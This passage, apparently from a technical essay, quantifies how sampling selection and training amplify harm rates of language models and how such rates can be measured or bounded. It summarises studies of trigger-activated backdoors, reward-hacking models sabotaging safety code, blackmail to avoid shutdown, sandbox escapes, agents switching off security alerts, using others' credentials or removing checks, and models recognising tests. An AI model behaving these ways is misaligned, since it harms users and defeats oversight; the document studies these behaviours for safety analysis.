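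No such picker exists in practice. The main practical picker was a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters that rated each image with one yes-or-no question. With 16 base images to choose from, it picked a correct one for 58.8% of prompts, 9.3 points below a single image from the trained model. The 16 images included a correct one for 75.6% of prompts, so the picker often missed it. Two weaker pickers reached only about 47%. Doubling the images to 32 raised the main picker's result only to 60.3%.

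Bhatnagar then had people judge the images without knowing which model had made them. The table shows the chosen base image's lead over one trained image, in percentage points.

| Who chose the base image | All 398 prompts | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter picker, from 16 (first check) | -5.5 | +2.2 | -36.7 |
| 8-billion-parameter picker, from 16 (second check) | -6.5 | +1.6 | -39.2 |
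| 38-billion-parameter picker, from 16 | -2.3 | +5.6 | -34.2 |
| Perfect picker, from 32 | -4.8 | +4.1 | -40.5 |
| A person, from 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | -40.5 |

The overall exchange rate mixes two very different cases. On prompts that didn't specify a position, a person who looked through three base images found a correct one about as often as a single trained image was correct. On prompts that did, a person found a correct image among eight base images for only 52% of prompts, while a single trained image was correct for 92%. People looked through the base images for each prompt one after another, which may have favoured the base model slightly, but the difference between the two kinds of prompt appeared in every check.

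For some prompts, sampling hardly helped. With up to 128 tries per model, the trained model solved 20 prompts that the base model didn't, and the base model solved three that the trained model didn't. Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries on those 20, and it solved ten. Eight of the remaining ten specified a position together with unusual colours.

If the base model fails a prompt 1,024 times, its success rate on that prompt is probably below about 1 in 340, though not necessarily zero. If the trained model gets the same prompt right half of the time, training has made success at least 170 times as likely, an increase of 7.4 bits. The amplification factor depends on the largest increase, so the average of 2.9 bits would badly understate the selection done in training. Both figures are for correct images, and training may have changed the probability of harmful images by a larger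 or smaller factor.

The gains also varied more between prompts than the formula for KL-penalised training predicts. Under that formula, training multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor for every prompt. The factor averaged about six here, but chance could not explain 69% of its variation between prompts, and training helped most where the base model was weakest. Bhatnagar cautions that real training stops short of the formula's optimum and applies the penalty differently.

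The choice between the two methods also depends on how many prompts a service handles. Best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt as generating a single image, so 1,000 GPU-hours of training would save more compute than they use after about 134,000 prompts.

The human checks also show how a fresh measurement can go wrong. In the first check, people found the picker's choice 5.5 points behind the trained model. The gap was 10.8 points with the detector judge, which resembles the reward used in training, largely because it rejected more of the base model's correct images. There was no gap with the vision-language judge, which resembles the picker. It accepted 35% of the picker's wrong images but only 19% of the trained model's. A picker tends to choose wrong images whose mistakes it can't detect, and a similar judge misses the same mistakes.

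Bhatnagar tried two other vision-language models as the judge, one from another family and one four times as large, and both were lenient in the same way. In the second check, making the original judge much stricter reduced the share of wrong picks it accepted only from 40.9% to 40.0%. He recommends that people check the selected images by hand.

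## Does a more capable base model also have a higher harm rate?

Switching to a better base model changes the harm rate h as well as the success rate p. Since the ratio h/p determines whether a task fits its budget, the switch helps only if p rises by a larger factor than h.

For near-certain success on the four-function program, this ratio can be at most 1 in 10,000. The original model's ratio is 1 in 100, which is a hundred times too high. The better model is right one time in 100. If it is harmful no more often than the original, its ratio is 1 in 10,000 and the task just fits the budget. If it is harmful ten times as often, the ratio is 1 in 1,000, which is still an improvement, but the budget shrinks to 3.3 bits and the task needs 6.64. If it is harmful a hundred times as often, the ratio is 1 in 100 again and the developer has gained nothing.

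### Harms that take skill

Some harms are mistakes. A better programmer leaves fewer security holes by accident, so for these harms a more capable model has a lower h. Other harms take skill, and a better model may succeed at them where a weaker one tried and failed.

Suppose both models attempt some harm equally often, and the harm succeeds only if k parts of it come out right, each as hard as one of the four functions. The better model gets each part right 31.6% of the time instead of 10%. Successful harm therefore becomes 3.16^k times as common, while correct programs become 3.16^4, or 100, times as common.

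| Parts the harm needs (k) | Harm rate of the better model | Ratio of harm to success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | about 1 in 316,000 | about 1 in 3,160 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

If the model's inclinations stay the same, a better base model improves the ratio of successes to harms only for harms that need fewer parts than the task. When a harm needs more parts than the task, its rate rises faster than the success rate.

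A weak model is incapable of some harms. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. When an upgrade makes a model capable of a new harm, the rate of that harm rises from roughly zero, and no multiple of the old rate is a safe estimate of the new one.

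### Tuning that raises harm

Many better models are existing models that have been fine-tuned, meaning given extra training. Fine-tuning can also change a model's inclinations, even on subjects the training didn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of such questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

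Training on the same insecure code did not cause this misalignment when the user in the examples requested the code for a security class, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. It gave misaligned answers almost only when the phrase was present, so a developer who didn't know the phrase would have measured a harm rate close to zero.

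The damage varies widely from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activations on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This might help a developer decide where to look for new harms, but avoiding them looks harder. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules and found no strong run that left the model better aligned while fitting the training data equally well.

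Betley and colleagues chose bad examples on purpose, but MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, got a similar effect from a kind of training that developers actually use. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those cheats worked. One cheat was to end the test program early so that it reported success. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When working on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

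Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats, but it kept misbehaving when it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

The researchers designed both experiments to produce the effect, so the rates show how steeply harm can rise but not how often ordinary tuning raises it. The second experiment is directly relevant to the four-function program because the obvious way to raise p is to reward programs that pass a test. If the test is weak and half of the passing programs cheat, the true success rate is half the rate the developer measures. The ratio of harm to success is then twice as high as it appears, even if h stays the same.

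### Training that lowers harm

Training can also reduce harm, sometimes by a large factor. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When a model could act, it behaved the way its pre-training text had taught it to expect an AI to behave, and much of that expectation probably came from science fiction.

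Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
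| The same kind of scenarios, with the assistant also explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats in which the assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the answers mattered more than anything else in the advice chats. In the last step of preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

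A fall from 22% to 1% would be worth 4.5 bits if it carried over to the developer's own task, but two models with the same test score can differ in how well their improvement carries over. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the test did not improve results on separate audits, while the model trained on advice did better on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

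The team also changed the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave, by training it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind persisted through later reinforcement learning.

This result and the arithmetic both lend some support to the commenter on Jermyn's post who worried more about an unsafe base distribution than about the statistical trade-off. If the base model is harmful one time in 1,000 instead of one in a million, the developer loses 10 bits, which is more than the whole budget. A single draw without any selection then already exceeds the limit, and no refinement of the selection method can make up for that. But in the original model, the trade-off still matters when h is small.

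Newer models can be both more capable and better behaved. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that a model must not leave. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used outside credentials or files in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

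Ability rose over the same period. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi uses Anthropic's capability index to estimate that Mythos 5.2 is almost twice as likely as Mythos 5.1 to succeed at a given task. If both changes applied to one developer's task, the ratio of harm to success would have fallen by a factor of about 13, or 3.7 bits, in a single upgrade. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different tests and success can't double on a task that the older model already completes most of the time.

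There are reasons not to rely on such a gain. Lindsey (2026), writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character tend to change what it does in a limited range of situations. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' results for test-like scenarios better than their results for advice and stories, and their experiments used older models. Also, although Mythos 5.1's rate in the weakened sandbox was about half that of Mythos 5, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

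### From staged scenarios to deployment

A rate from a staged scenario is the chance of harm when the model meets that kind of temptation. To get a harm rate for real use, the developer has to multiply it by how often the temptation arises, then add up the results for every kind of situation. If one programming job in 10,000 tempted the model as strongly as the weakened sandbox did, Mythos 5's rate of 39% would contribute 39 harmful outputs per million jobs, and Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% would contribute about three. Even the lower figure is three times the limit for the four-function program with a model that succeeds one time in 100. If the temptation arose once in ten million jobs, both figures would be negligible.

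Staged tests are more useful for comparing two candidate models on the same kind of work, because the unknown frequency affects both models in the same way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives some evidence for this. In a study of how models respond to warnings, those that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production, although the test and production rates differed.

Monitoring a model in real use gives rates that need no such conversion, but it also has gaps. OpenAI points out that monitors can miss misbehaviour, that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next, and that some serious failures are too rare to appear in routine traffic. In one failure that monitoring did catch, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts.

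OpenAI uses other AI agents as auditors to find the rarest failures. They change the task and the environment, watch how the model responds and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. This kind of search can show that a harm is possible but can't measure the harm rate, because the auditors look for the inputs most likely to cause trouble.

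### Measuring a rare harm

After changing the base model, the direct way to support a claim that the harm rate is low is to draw many outputs and find no harm. If the true rate is h, the chance that N independent draws are all harmless is (1 - h)^N, or about e^(-hN). This falls to 5% when hN reaches 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20, so about 3/h harmless draws give 95% confidence that the rate is below h. For a rate of one in a million, that is the earlier figure of 3 million draws, which cost $30,000 at one cent each and all need to be reviewed.

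A model that is only just safe enough will usually fail this test. If its true harm rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 3 million draws. A model needs a true rate of about 1 in 4.3 million to have an even chance of passing. A developer who wants to allow for one harmful output has to plan for about 4.7 million draws from the start, because adding draws after a bad result would make a lucky pass more likely.

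The program fits when the harm rate h is at most H × p, where p is the success rate. A model that succeeds more often can therefore have a higher harm rate and still fit. Showing that it fits also takes fewer draws, because a higher harm rate is easier to rule out.

| Success on the program (p) | Highest harm rate that fits | Harm-free draws needed | Cost at one cent per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | $3 million |
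| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 3 million | $30,000 |
| 1 in 16 | 1 in 160,000 | 480,000 | $4,800 |
| about 2 in 3 | about 1 in 15,000 | about 46,000 | about $460 |

A model that writes a correct program two times in three could have a harm rate about 65 times the original model's and still stay within the safety limit. The developer could show that its harm rate is low enough with fewer than 50,000 draws. For the original model, the developer would have to show a harm rate of 1 in 100 million, a hundredth of its actual rate.

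A developer with access to a model's weights can also calculate a lower bound on its harm rate. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search through partial answers, prioritizing fairly likely ones with internal activations that resemble those of harmful answers. They then add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. The true harm rate includes these answers, so it can't be lower than this total.

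In one test, researchers asked a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 for the best ways to rob a bank. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answer, so the harm rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10%. With the same number of tokens, the search found harmful answers with a total probability of 1.34 in a million, which refutes any claim that the harm rate on this prompt is below one in a million. If the true rate is close to that total, random sampling would need about 750,000 answers on average to find a harmful one.

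A low result from the search doesn't show that a model is safe, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Microsoft's Phi-4 how to make an explosive, one run gave a lower bound of about 3 in 100 trillion, while the upper bound from sampling was 28%. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe still needs the 3/h draws. The method also covers only one prompt at a time, and the result depends on what counts as harmful. Several of the tests used a list of forbidden words, so an answer could count as harmful just for naming a common chemical.

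The bounds also changed with temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are. For one prompt to the Llama model, the lower bound rose from about 4 in 10 billion billion at a temperature of 0.2 to about 6 in 10 million at 0.8. The true rates may differ much less, but a developer who plans to select among varied draws should still measure harm at the temperature they will use for selection.

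### Models that suspect a test

The 3/h rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, but newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, mentioned suspected testing more often than those from any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

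Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activations to look for unvoiced suspicion that it was being tested. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

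It isn't obvious whether tests make a model look more or less safe than it is. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, although one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Part of the gap may come from what a model believes the test is for. For instance, a model that takes a warning for part of a puzzle might ignore it in the test and obey it in production.

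The danger for a developer who wants an upper limit on harm is that the model behaves better in tests than in use. Suppose it recognises 43% of the test draws as tests, regardless of whether they carry any risk, and is always harmless on those. Only the other 57% show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the developer needs about 5.3 million draws instead of 3 million. If it recognises exactly the prompts on which it would otherwise do harm, no number of harm-free draws can establish an upper limit on its harm rate in use.

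Reading the model's written reasoning won't always reveal which case applies. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests. OpenAI, for example, has models continue de-identified conversations from production, and for tasks that involve tools, a second language model imitates the tools' replies. Inconsistencies in the imitated replies can reveal that it is a test, and more capable models are better at spotting them.

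## Do bits of selection add up across subtasks?

When a developer selects the four functions one at a time, each selection makes a function at most ten times as likely, which is 3.32 bits, or half the budget. But the user receives all four functions together, so the harm bound depends on how much more likely selection has made the finished program.

### Factors multiply

If the base model writes the functions independently, the probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its four functions. Selecting each function separately preserves this, so for a program made of functions y₁ to y₄,

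selected(program)/base(program) = selected(y₁)/base(y₁) × selected(y₂)/base(y₂) × selected(y₃)/base(y₃) × selected(y₄)/base(y₄).

Each ratio on the right is at most 10, so their product is at most 10,000, and any program made of four passing functions reaches that limit. Amplification factors multiply, so their bits add, and four functions at 3.32 bits each come to 13.3 bits. This is the same as for selecting the whole program, and twice the budget.

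With a perfect test for each function, the two procedures give the same programs with the same probabilities. Suppose a back door has four pieces, one in each function, and does nothing unless all four are present. Each piece passes its function's test, and the base model writes each one 3.16% of the time, so it writes the complete back door one time in a million. A developer who draws whole programs until one passes every test raises that chance 10,000-fold, to 1%. A developer who selects the functions separately raises the chance of each piece from 3.16% to 31.6%, so the chance of the complete back door is also about 1% (0.316⁴).

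The same is true of Simon's burglar. Hearing the dials click saves him almost all the work, but either way he ends up with the one combination in 100^10 that opens the safe. Selecting that combination takes 66.4 bits, or 6.64 for each of the ten dials.

Splitting takes little compute because ten versions of each of four functions can be combined into 10,000 different programs. The rule that n draws give an amplification factor of at most n therefore holds only if each draw is a whole output. Here the selection should be counted as 13.3 bits (log2 of 10,000). Treating the 40 functions as ten programs' worth of draws would give 3.3 bits, which is ten bits too low.

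A developer can still split the task and stay within the budget by limiting the total selection across subtasks. For example, they could draw each of the first two functions until it passes, which uses up the whole factor of 100, and accept the first draw of the other two. This requires generating as much code as 5.5 whole programs, and the result is right 1% of the time, the most that any method can achieve with a factor of 100. Best-of-100 on whole programs does about equally well but requires generating 18 times as much code, so splitting reduces the code generated but not the amount of selection the task needs.

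### The chain rule and best-of-n in blocks

KL divergences add up across subtasks too. For two functions, the logarithm of the program's ratio is the sum of two terms:

log[selected(y₁, y₂)/base(y₁, y₂)] = log[selected(y₁)/base(y₁)] + log[selected(y₂ | y₁)/base(y₂ | y₁)],

where y₂ | y₁ means the second function given the first. The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over the selected programs. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the total is the KL divergence for the first function plus the average KL divergence for the second. Repeating this step brings in the third and fourth functions. This is the chain rule for KL divergence, and it holds even if the functions are not independent.

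With perfect tests, every function that passes has a ratio of exactly 10, so each contributes log(10), or 2.30 nats. The program's total is 9.21 nats, which is again 13.3 bits.

KL divergences didn't add up for successive rounds of best-of-4, because the second round selected again among the first round's outputs. When the task is split into subtasks, selecting the second function doesn't change the first, so the first function's average stays the same.

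Beirami and colleagues prove a general result for best-of-n applied block by block, a method that Mudgal and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model writes n versions of the next block of text, a scorer picks the best one, and the model continues from there. (The scorer has to be able to rate unfinished text.) The KL divergence from the base model is then at most

(average number of blocks) × (log(n) - (n-1)/n).

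The proof uses the chain rule. The first block contributes at most the amount given by the usual best-of-n formula, and the rest is the same problem with one fewer block. The bound uses the average number of blocks because some texts end sooner than others.

Suppose a developer splits a text into four blocks and runs best-of-16 on each. The developer draws 64 blocks, the same number as in best-of-16 on the whole text, but the KL bound is four times as large, at 7.34 nats instead of 1.84. To get a bound that high from whole texts, the developer would have to draw about 4,200 of them. The cap on amplification grows even more, from 16 to 16⁴, or 65,536.

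| Blocks, with n = 16 for each | Cost in whole texts | Most bits of selection | KL bound (nats) | Bound on harm if h is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 1.84 | 1 in 62,500 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 3.67 | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 7.34 | about 1 in 15 |
| 8 | 16 | 32 | 14.7 | none |

These are upper limits, and the true figures are lower if the blocks are so short that many of the 16 versions are identical. But the extra selection is also why people use the method. Beirami and colleagues describe it as scoring an exponentially large number of complete texts, and report that it generally reaches a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with an n one-tenth as large.

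*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows in a simplified setting that splitting a task changes how many samples selection takes, but not the total amount of selection. A text has m independent parts, and its score is the average of the parts' scores. As in KL-penalised training, the best trade-off between score and KL divergence comes from multiplying the probability of each text by e^(score/λ), for some constant λ, and rescaling. Because the score is an average, this factor is a product of one factor per part. Ideal selection on the parts therefore gives the same distribution as ideal selection on whole texts. Best-of-n only approximates this ideal, and it becomes less efficient on longer whole texts because a text in which nearly every part scores well rarely turns up among n draws. The paper acknowledges that real language fits neither the independence assumption nor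 the averaging assumption.

### A budget for a whole text

If bits add up, a developer who splits a task needs one budget for the whole output and a way to divide it among the parts. In *Anchored Decoding*, Jacqueline He, Jonathan Hayase and colleagues present a system that does this token by token to prevent language models from copying protected books. It combines a safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a risky model that is more capable but may have memorised protected works.

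For each token, the system looks for probabilities as close as possible to the risky model's, subject to a limit on their KL divergence from the safe model's. The answer is a weighted geometric mean of the two,

safe^(1-w) × risky^w,

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The weight w is as large as the limit allows. If the risky model is already within the limit, w is 1 and the system uses its probabilities unchanged. If the limit is zero, the safe model chooses the token alone.

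By the chain rule, the KL divergence of the whole text from the safe model is at most K, the sum of the limits. This satisfies near access-freeness, a guarantee that Vyas, Kakade and Barak introduced in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. The guarantee requires a model's output for any prompt to stay within a fixed divergence of a model that never had access to the protected work.

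Giving every token the same limit would waste much of the budget, because the two models often agree. The system instead carries unused budget forward. If the budget grows by k nats per token, the limit for token number t is

t × k - (nats used so far) - (charge for the prompt),

or zero if this is negative. With k = 2 and no charge, if the first two tokens use 0.4 nats between them, the third can use up to 5.6.

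The charge applies to prompts likely to lead to copying, such as the opening line of a famous novel. For each token of the prompt, the system computes the log ratio of the risky model's probability to the safe model's, then averages the five largest ratios. A high average suggests that the risky model has memorised the passage. With a charge of 5 nats and k = 2, the safe model writes the first two tokens alone, and 1 nat is available for the third. The team found that copying usually starts near the beginning of a continuation, so restricting the early tokens is most effective.

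They tested the system by having it continue excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and write short biographies. In one test, the risky model was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and the safe model had 1.8 billion. The table gives each method's best results among settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the two models.

| Method | Factual claims that checked out | Fluency (1 to 5) |
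|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, the best competing method | 44% | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.02 |

The system ran only about 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone. Carrying budget forward gave a better trade-off than either a fixed limit per token or letting the risky model write freely until the budget was gone. However, the limit holds back rare facts that only the risky model can supply, because they look much like memorised text. A more capable safe model reduces this problem, just as a better base model reduces the selection a task needs.

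The main version limits an average, the KL divergence, but the team also built a version that limits the largest ratio, which gives it a true selection budget. It caps each token's probability at e^(limit) times the safe model's. The limits add up in the same way, so no text can become more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model. This version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency but got fewer facts right. The team prefer KL for copyright because they think a worst-case limit is too strict when courts look for substantial similarity between works.

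The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The texts were up to 200 tokens long, and the team tried values of k from 0.1 to 20, so K ranged from 20 to 4,000 nats. Even 20 nats is 29 bits, a factor of almost 500 million, which is useless against a harm that occurs once in a million outputs. The guarantee can still rule out copying, because the safe model is so unlikely to produce an exact copy. If it gives each token of a 100-token passage a 10% chance, it writes the passage one time in 10^100. With K at 20 nats, a cap on the largest ratio keeps the chance of copying the passage below 1 in 10^91, while a KL limit allows a chance of about 9%.

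At 5 nats per token, neither version rules out copying the passage every time, because copying takes 230 nats and the first 100 tokens are allowed 500. At such settings, any fall in copying is an experimental finding that the guarantee doesn't explain.

The budget also resets with every prompt. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* points out that near access-freeness guarantees nothing about many prompts taken together, and proves that a model can satisfy it and still enable verbatim copying. A user who requests a book in ten instalments gets ten budgets, which add up by the chain rule.

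### Why privacy losses can grow more slowly

Differential privacy uses the same kind of measure, and there the total can grow more slowly than the sum. A differentially private system adds random noise to its answers about a database. The noise ensures that including any one person's record changes the probability of an answer by a factor between e^(-ε) and e^ε. The logarithm of that factor is called the privacy loss.

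Under the basic rule, if each of k answers has a privacy loss limit of ε, their combined limit is kε. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) credits this rule to Dwork and colleagues and describes a long series of tighter ones. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) compares the basic rule with "advanced composition", which allows a small probability that the loss exceeds the limit. To keep the total loss fixed as k increases, the noise in each answer has to grow in proportion to k under the basic rule, but only in proportion to the square root of k under advanced composition.

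The saving is possible because privacy losses partly cancel. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) analyses a case in which each loss is either +ε or -ε. With ε = 0.1, this could be a system that answers yes-or-no questions about a person truthfully 52.5% of the time and falsely 47.5% of the time. A true answer has a loss of +0.1 and a false one -0.1. Over 100 answers, the total loss could reach 10 nats, a factor of 22,000, but only if every answer is true, which has a probability of about 1 in 10^28. The average total is 0.5 nats, and the probability that the total exceeds 5.8 nats, a factor of about 330, is less than one in a million. As Dwork and Rothblum (2016) explain in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, the total loss is a random quantity that stays close to its average.

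The average loss is low because the limit applies in both directions. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) uses a lemma from Dwork and colleagues that if neither distribution makes anything more than e^ε times as likely as the other does, the KL divergence between them is at most ε(e^ε - 1). For ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.0105 nats, about a tenth of the maximum loss, and Dwork and Rothblum halve the bound.

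A pass-or-fail test doesn't meet this condition, because it cuts the probability of rejected outputs to zero. Rejected functions have log ratios far below zero, but they never appear in the finished program, so they don't lower its total. Every function in the program has the same log ratio, 2.30 nats, so the total is always 9.21 nats and the average equals the maximum.

Allowing for rare exceptions reduces the total slightly for best-of-n, because its log ratio varies with the rank of the chosen output. For best-of-16, the log ratio is at most 2.77 nats and averages 1.84, so over 100 blocks the total could reach 277 nats but averages 184. The reduction is therefore at most about a third, and the total still grows in proportion to the number of blocks. The exceptions also have to be rarer than the tolerated harm rate, since each one might be harmful.

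Selection would have to be very weak to get the larger saving. If it raised or lowered the probability of every version of a function by at most a factor of e^0.1, the success rate on that function could rise only from 10% to about 11%.

A better way of counting couldn't lower the four-function program's total, because 13.3 bits is also its selection floor. Advanced composition helps when the sum overstates the total, but here the sum is exact.

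### The bits in a million-step run

By this count, the longest run of split selection so far used an absurd amount. MAKER had a language model vote on each of 1,048,575 moves in the Towers of Hanoi, and Meyerson and colleagues had put the model's error rate at 0.22% per move. Making a typical move certain to be right therefore takes log2(1/0.9978), or 0.0032 bits, and the whole run takes about 3,330 bits. (With an error rate of 0.2%, it would be about 3,030.)

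This figure is the selection floor for the task, so no method could reliably produce a perfect run with less. The true total is probably higher, because mistakes are not spread evenly. A move the model gets right only half the time needs a full bit of selection, as much as 315 typical moves combined.

No realistic safety budget comes close to 3,330 bits. To guarantee a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for the run, the developer would have to know that the base model does harm in fewer than 1 in 10^1007 runs without voting, and no amount of testing could establish that.

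Yet the run doesn't look dangerous. On a typical move, voting raises the chance of the right answer from 99.78% to almost 100% and makes every other answer rarer, so no answer becomes more than 1.0022 times as likely. The move that wins the vote matches a single reply from the model 99.8% of the time.

The 3,330 bits measure how much voting raises the probability of the perfect solution, which is one specific sequence of a million moves. Without voting, the model would almost never produce it. The harm bound has to allow for this sequence being the harmful one. If harm could come only from a single bad move, the bound would vastly overstate the danger, and a developer who knew this could use a much tighter bound.

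## Is the harm confined to one subtask or spread over several?

Local harm lies within the output of a single subtask. For example, a function that sends users' passwords to a stranger does so whatever the other three functions contain. When harm is local, a program's total expected harm is the sum of the expected harm from each function. Other harm is joint, meaning that it arises only from several outputs together, like the back door with a piece in each function.

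Outside AI, there are familiar cases of things that are safe separately but harmful together. Sildenafil and nitroglycerin are each safe for many patients, but together they can lower blood pressure dangerously. In software, one programmer may delete an input check from function A because function B makes the same check, while a colleague deletes it from B because A makes it. Either deletion alone would be safe, but once both are merged, the program no longer checks that input.

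### Sums for local harm, products for joint harm

Suppose all the base model's harm is local and each of the four functions is harmful one time in 4 million, which adds up to one program in a million. Drawing a function until it passes its test makes any version at most ten times as likely, so each selected function is harmful at most 10 times in 4 million. The four chances add up to at most 1 in 100,000, well below the tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000.

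Selection has still made the finished program 10,000 times as likely, because bits add up across subtasks. But a harmful version of the first function can appear alongside any versions of the other three. Selecting among versions of the other three only moves probability between programs that contain the same harmful function, so their total probability doesn't change.

In general, if function i has harm rate hᵢ and amplification factor Aᵢ, the bound for local harm is

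A₁h₁ + A₂h₂ + A₃h₃ + A₄h₄,

while the bound for joint harm that needs all four functions is A₁ × A₂ × A₃ × A₄ × h. Harms that need two or three functions fall in between, with one factor of ten for each function.

| Functions the harm needs | Most that selection can multiply it | Bound on harm if h is 1 in a million | Within the limit of 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
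| 2 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Just |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | No |

A small share of joint harm is enough to put the total bound over the limit. If 99% of the base model's harmful programs are harmful because of one function and 1% are harmful only because of all four together, the joint harms contribute ten times as much to the bound as the local ones, and the total is about 1 in 9,100. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to show that joint harms make up at most 0.9% of the harmful programs.

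### What splitting adds when harm is local

With perfect tests, selecting whole programs produces the same programs with the same probabilities as selecting each function separately. Harm confined to one function therefore rises at most tenfold either way, and splitting the task only reduces the number of draws needed. Splitting is safer when the score is flawed.

Suppose the developer draws 10,000 whole programs and keeps the fastest one that passes the tests. A login function that skips the password check might be so fast that any program containing it wins. All 13.3 bits of selection then act on that function, and harm may rise 10,000-fold, to 1%, even though it is confined to one subtask. If the developer instead keeps the best of ten versions of each function, the login function gets at most 3.32 bits of selection, however misleading its score is.

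Best-of-10 finds a correct version of a function 65% of the time, so all four functions are right in 18% of programs. But if the harm is confined to one function, the budget of 6.64 bits applies to each function rather than to their total, and the developer can take the best of 100 versions of each. This takes as much sampling as drawing 100 whole programs.

| Method | Chance of a correct program, with tests that never pass a wrong version | Bound on local harm |
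|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 whole programs | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best of 100 versions of each function | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

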